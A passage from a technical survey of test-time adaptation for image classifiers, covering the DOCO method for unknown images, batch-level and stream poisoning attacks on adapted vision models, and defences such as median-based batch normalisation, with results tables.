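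|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 49.8% | 49.8% | 68.0% |
| Tent | 58.1% | 22.4% | 50.9% |
| CoTTA | 50.1% | 49.5% | 64.5% |
| EATA | 59.9% | 52.9% | 67.3% |
| UniEnt | 59.1% | 57.8% | 77.0% |
| DOCO | 60.6% | 61.5% | 82.7% |

ViT-B/16 has no batch statistics for unknown images to contaminate, so they harmed Tent through training. The amount of harm depended heavily on what the images showed. Tent's accuracy was 3.8% when they showed textures and 55.3% when they came from SSB-Hard, the collection that was hardest for the unadapted model to distinguish from known images.

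DOCO, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, trains a prompt of eight entries and leaves the network unchanged. For each batch, it works in three steps:

1. It computes each image's features z with the current prompt and measures their distance from the nearest class, d = 1 − max_c cos(z, w_c), where w_c contains the classifier's weights for class c. A clustering algorithm splits the batch into a near group, which DOCO treats as known, and a far group.
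2. It updates the prompt on the near group alone. The loss compares the mean and standard deviation of the features with those of about 300 ordinary images. A second term discourages changes in how similar the images are to one another, so a batch of only cats and dogs doesn't have to imitate the whole training set.
3. It applies the new prompt to the far group. This should remove the effect of the corruption and leave the unfamiliar content easier to detect.

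The loss contains no predicted labels, so a wrong label can't directly become a training target. Much of the benefit comes from this choice of loss. The unadapted model scored 56.4% on a combined measure of accuracy and AUC, matching the statistics on the whole mixed batch gave 64.0%, and the full method gave 70.1%. Detection is still unreliable under severe shifts. On LAION-C, a harder set of six distortions, DOCO's AUC was 64.9% and its accuracy was 25.4%.

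### Attacks within one batch

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker who controls a few images in a batch can choose the label the model assigns to somebody else's image. The attacker is assumed to know the model's current weights and see the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. They do not need the training data or, for the main attack, to know which adaptation method is used.

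With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 3, 5 malicious images in a batch of 200 produced the attacker's chosen wrong label in 80.8% of trials with recomputed statistics and 75.7% with Tent. With 10 malicious images, the success rates rose to 99.5% and 98.7%. A ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10-C was harder to attack, with 40 malicious images, a fifth of the batch, succeeding in 92.8% of trials with recomputed statistics and 83.9% with Tent.

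The attacker can also try to damage all the other predictions. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised the error on the other images from 47.8% to 79.0% when the model used recomputed statistics. An attack on a single image can be much less noticeable. On CIFAR-10-C, a version designed to preserve the other predictions still succeeded in more than 75% of trials and lowered accuracy on the other images by only about 2 points.

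These attacks work mainly through the statistics shared across a batch, so most of the harm is limited to that batch. Methods that adapt to each image separately avoid the problem, but Wu and colleagues note that these methods are usually less accurate.

### Poisoning over time

Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, studied an attacker with no access to the deployed model's weights or predictions. The attacker knows the system's adaptation method, has data similar to its training set, and uses a substitute model to prepare malicious images. In one test, 10 such images reduced a test-time training model's accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%. When a tenth of the stream was malicious, accuracy fell by 6.1 points. These networks used group normalisation, so the damage must have been in the weights.

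Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that both earlier studies may overstate the danger. An ordinary user can't read other people's uploads, and images prepared for one batch may exploit that batch's statistics without damaging the training process. The attack by Cong and colleagues also delivered its malicious images before normal use began. Su and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the source model but not its current weights, sees predictions only for their own images, and has to send those images while others are using the system.

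In the experiments, standard networks adapted to the usual sequence of 15 corruptions at severity 5. The experiments covered seven attacks on the CIFAR benchmarks and five on ImageNet-C, with the malicious images spread evenly through the stream. For each method and benchmark, the table shows the error on other users' images without an attack and under the most damaging attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C: no attack | Worst attack | CIFAR-100-C: no attack | Worst attack | ImageNet-C: no attack | Worst attack |
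|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 43.8% | 43.8% | 46.2% | 46.2% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% | 60.3% | 92.1% | 63.5% | 78.0% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% | 32.2% | 47.3% | – | – |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 61.3% | 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% | 32.1% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 29.1% | 32.3% | 53.4% | 59.9% |

The results partly support the objection. Under these restrictions, the attack by Wu and colleagues raised Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C to only 26.0%. But Su and colleagues' own attacks made Tent and EATA worse than no adaptation on both CIFAR benchmarks. CoTTA and ROID lost little accuracy on those benchmarks but more on ImageNet-C. When the malicious images arrived in a burst, CoTTA's error on ImageNet-C reached 72.4%.

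Keeping the current weights secret offered little protection. The attacker trained a copy of the model on the original's predictions, and on CIFAR-10-C this copy was as useful for attacking Tent as the real weights. One older attack instead lowered Tent's error on CIFAR-100-C from 60.3% to 33.9%, perhaps because the added images interrupted a collapse already under way.

### Defences and what they cost

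*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the mean in batch normalisation with the median. In the earlier example, the value of 20 moved the mean from 0 to 2, but the median stays between 0 and 0.25. Park and colleagues prove that malicious values can't move the median arbitrarily far unless they make up at least half the batch.

The proof doesn't cover the variance, which MedBN still calculates by averaging squared distances from the median. In the example, the standard deviation is still about 6, so normalisation keeps the sign of the value 1 but shrinks it to between 0.1 and 0.2. A median-based measure of spread gave stronger protection but reduced accuracy substantially.

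The table compares the two versions for a network that only recomputes its statistics, at severity 5 with batches of 200. The attacker knows the weights, the other images and the defence.

| Benchmark and network | Malicious share | Attack success, mean | Attack success, median | Error without attack, mean | Error without attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-26 | 20% | 83.9% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
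| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-26 | 20% | 91.8% | 2.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 10% | 97.8% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

Using the median lowers accuracy by less than a point on the CIFAR benchmarks and by about 3 points on ImageNet-C. The protection weakens as the attacker controls more of the batch. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded in 38.3% of trials when 40% of the images were malicious. Park and colleagues also tried disguising the malicious images by matching their median to that of the other images, but this attack was weaker than the main one.

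MedBN protects the statistics but leaves the training loss unchanged. When the attacker targeted every batch instead of one, Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 28.1% to 35.7% with the mean and from 20.3% to 25.8% with MedBN. Damage building up in the weights cannot explain all of the increase, because error also rose from 31.0% to 35.3% when the statistics were only recomputed, which carries nothing forward from one batch to the next.

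Wu and colleagues blended in the stored training statistics, which an attacker can't change, and used only those in the last few layers. On ImageNet-C, the combination cut the success rate of an attack with 20 malicious images by about 50 percentage points with almost no loss of accuracy. More malicious images could still overcome this defense.

Filters that remove uncertain images are a poor defence against attacks. Park and colleagues found that malicious images tended to have low entropy and small gradients, so they passed the filters in ETA and SoTTA. When 20% of a batch was malicious, at least 15% of the images that passed were malicious. SoTTA still reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10-C to 21.5%, but a running average of the statistics without any filter reduced it to 18.2%.

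Su and colleagues started with plain entropy minimisation and added protections one by one against poisoning over time. They tested each version on CIFAR-10-C against one attack that makes predictions uncertain and another that makes them confidently wrong.

| Protection | Error, uncertain predictions | Error, confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Entropy threshold | 35.9% | 46.2% |
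| With agreement across altered copies | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| With an averaged teacher | 19.8% | 20.2% |
| With random restoration of weights | 20.3% | 20.4% |

Using the threshold alone left the model worse than no adaptation under the second attack, which Su and colleagues had designed to get past such filters. Altered copies and averaging helped against both attacks but required the extra computation and memory that CoTTA needs. Neither attack specifically targets averaging, so an attacker who planned for it might do more damage.
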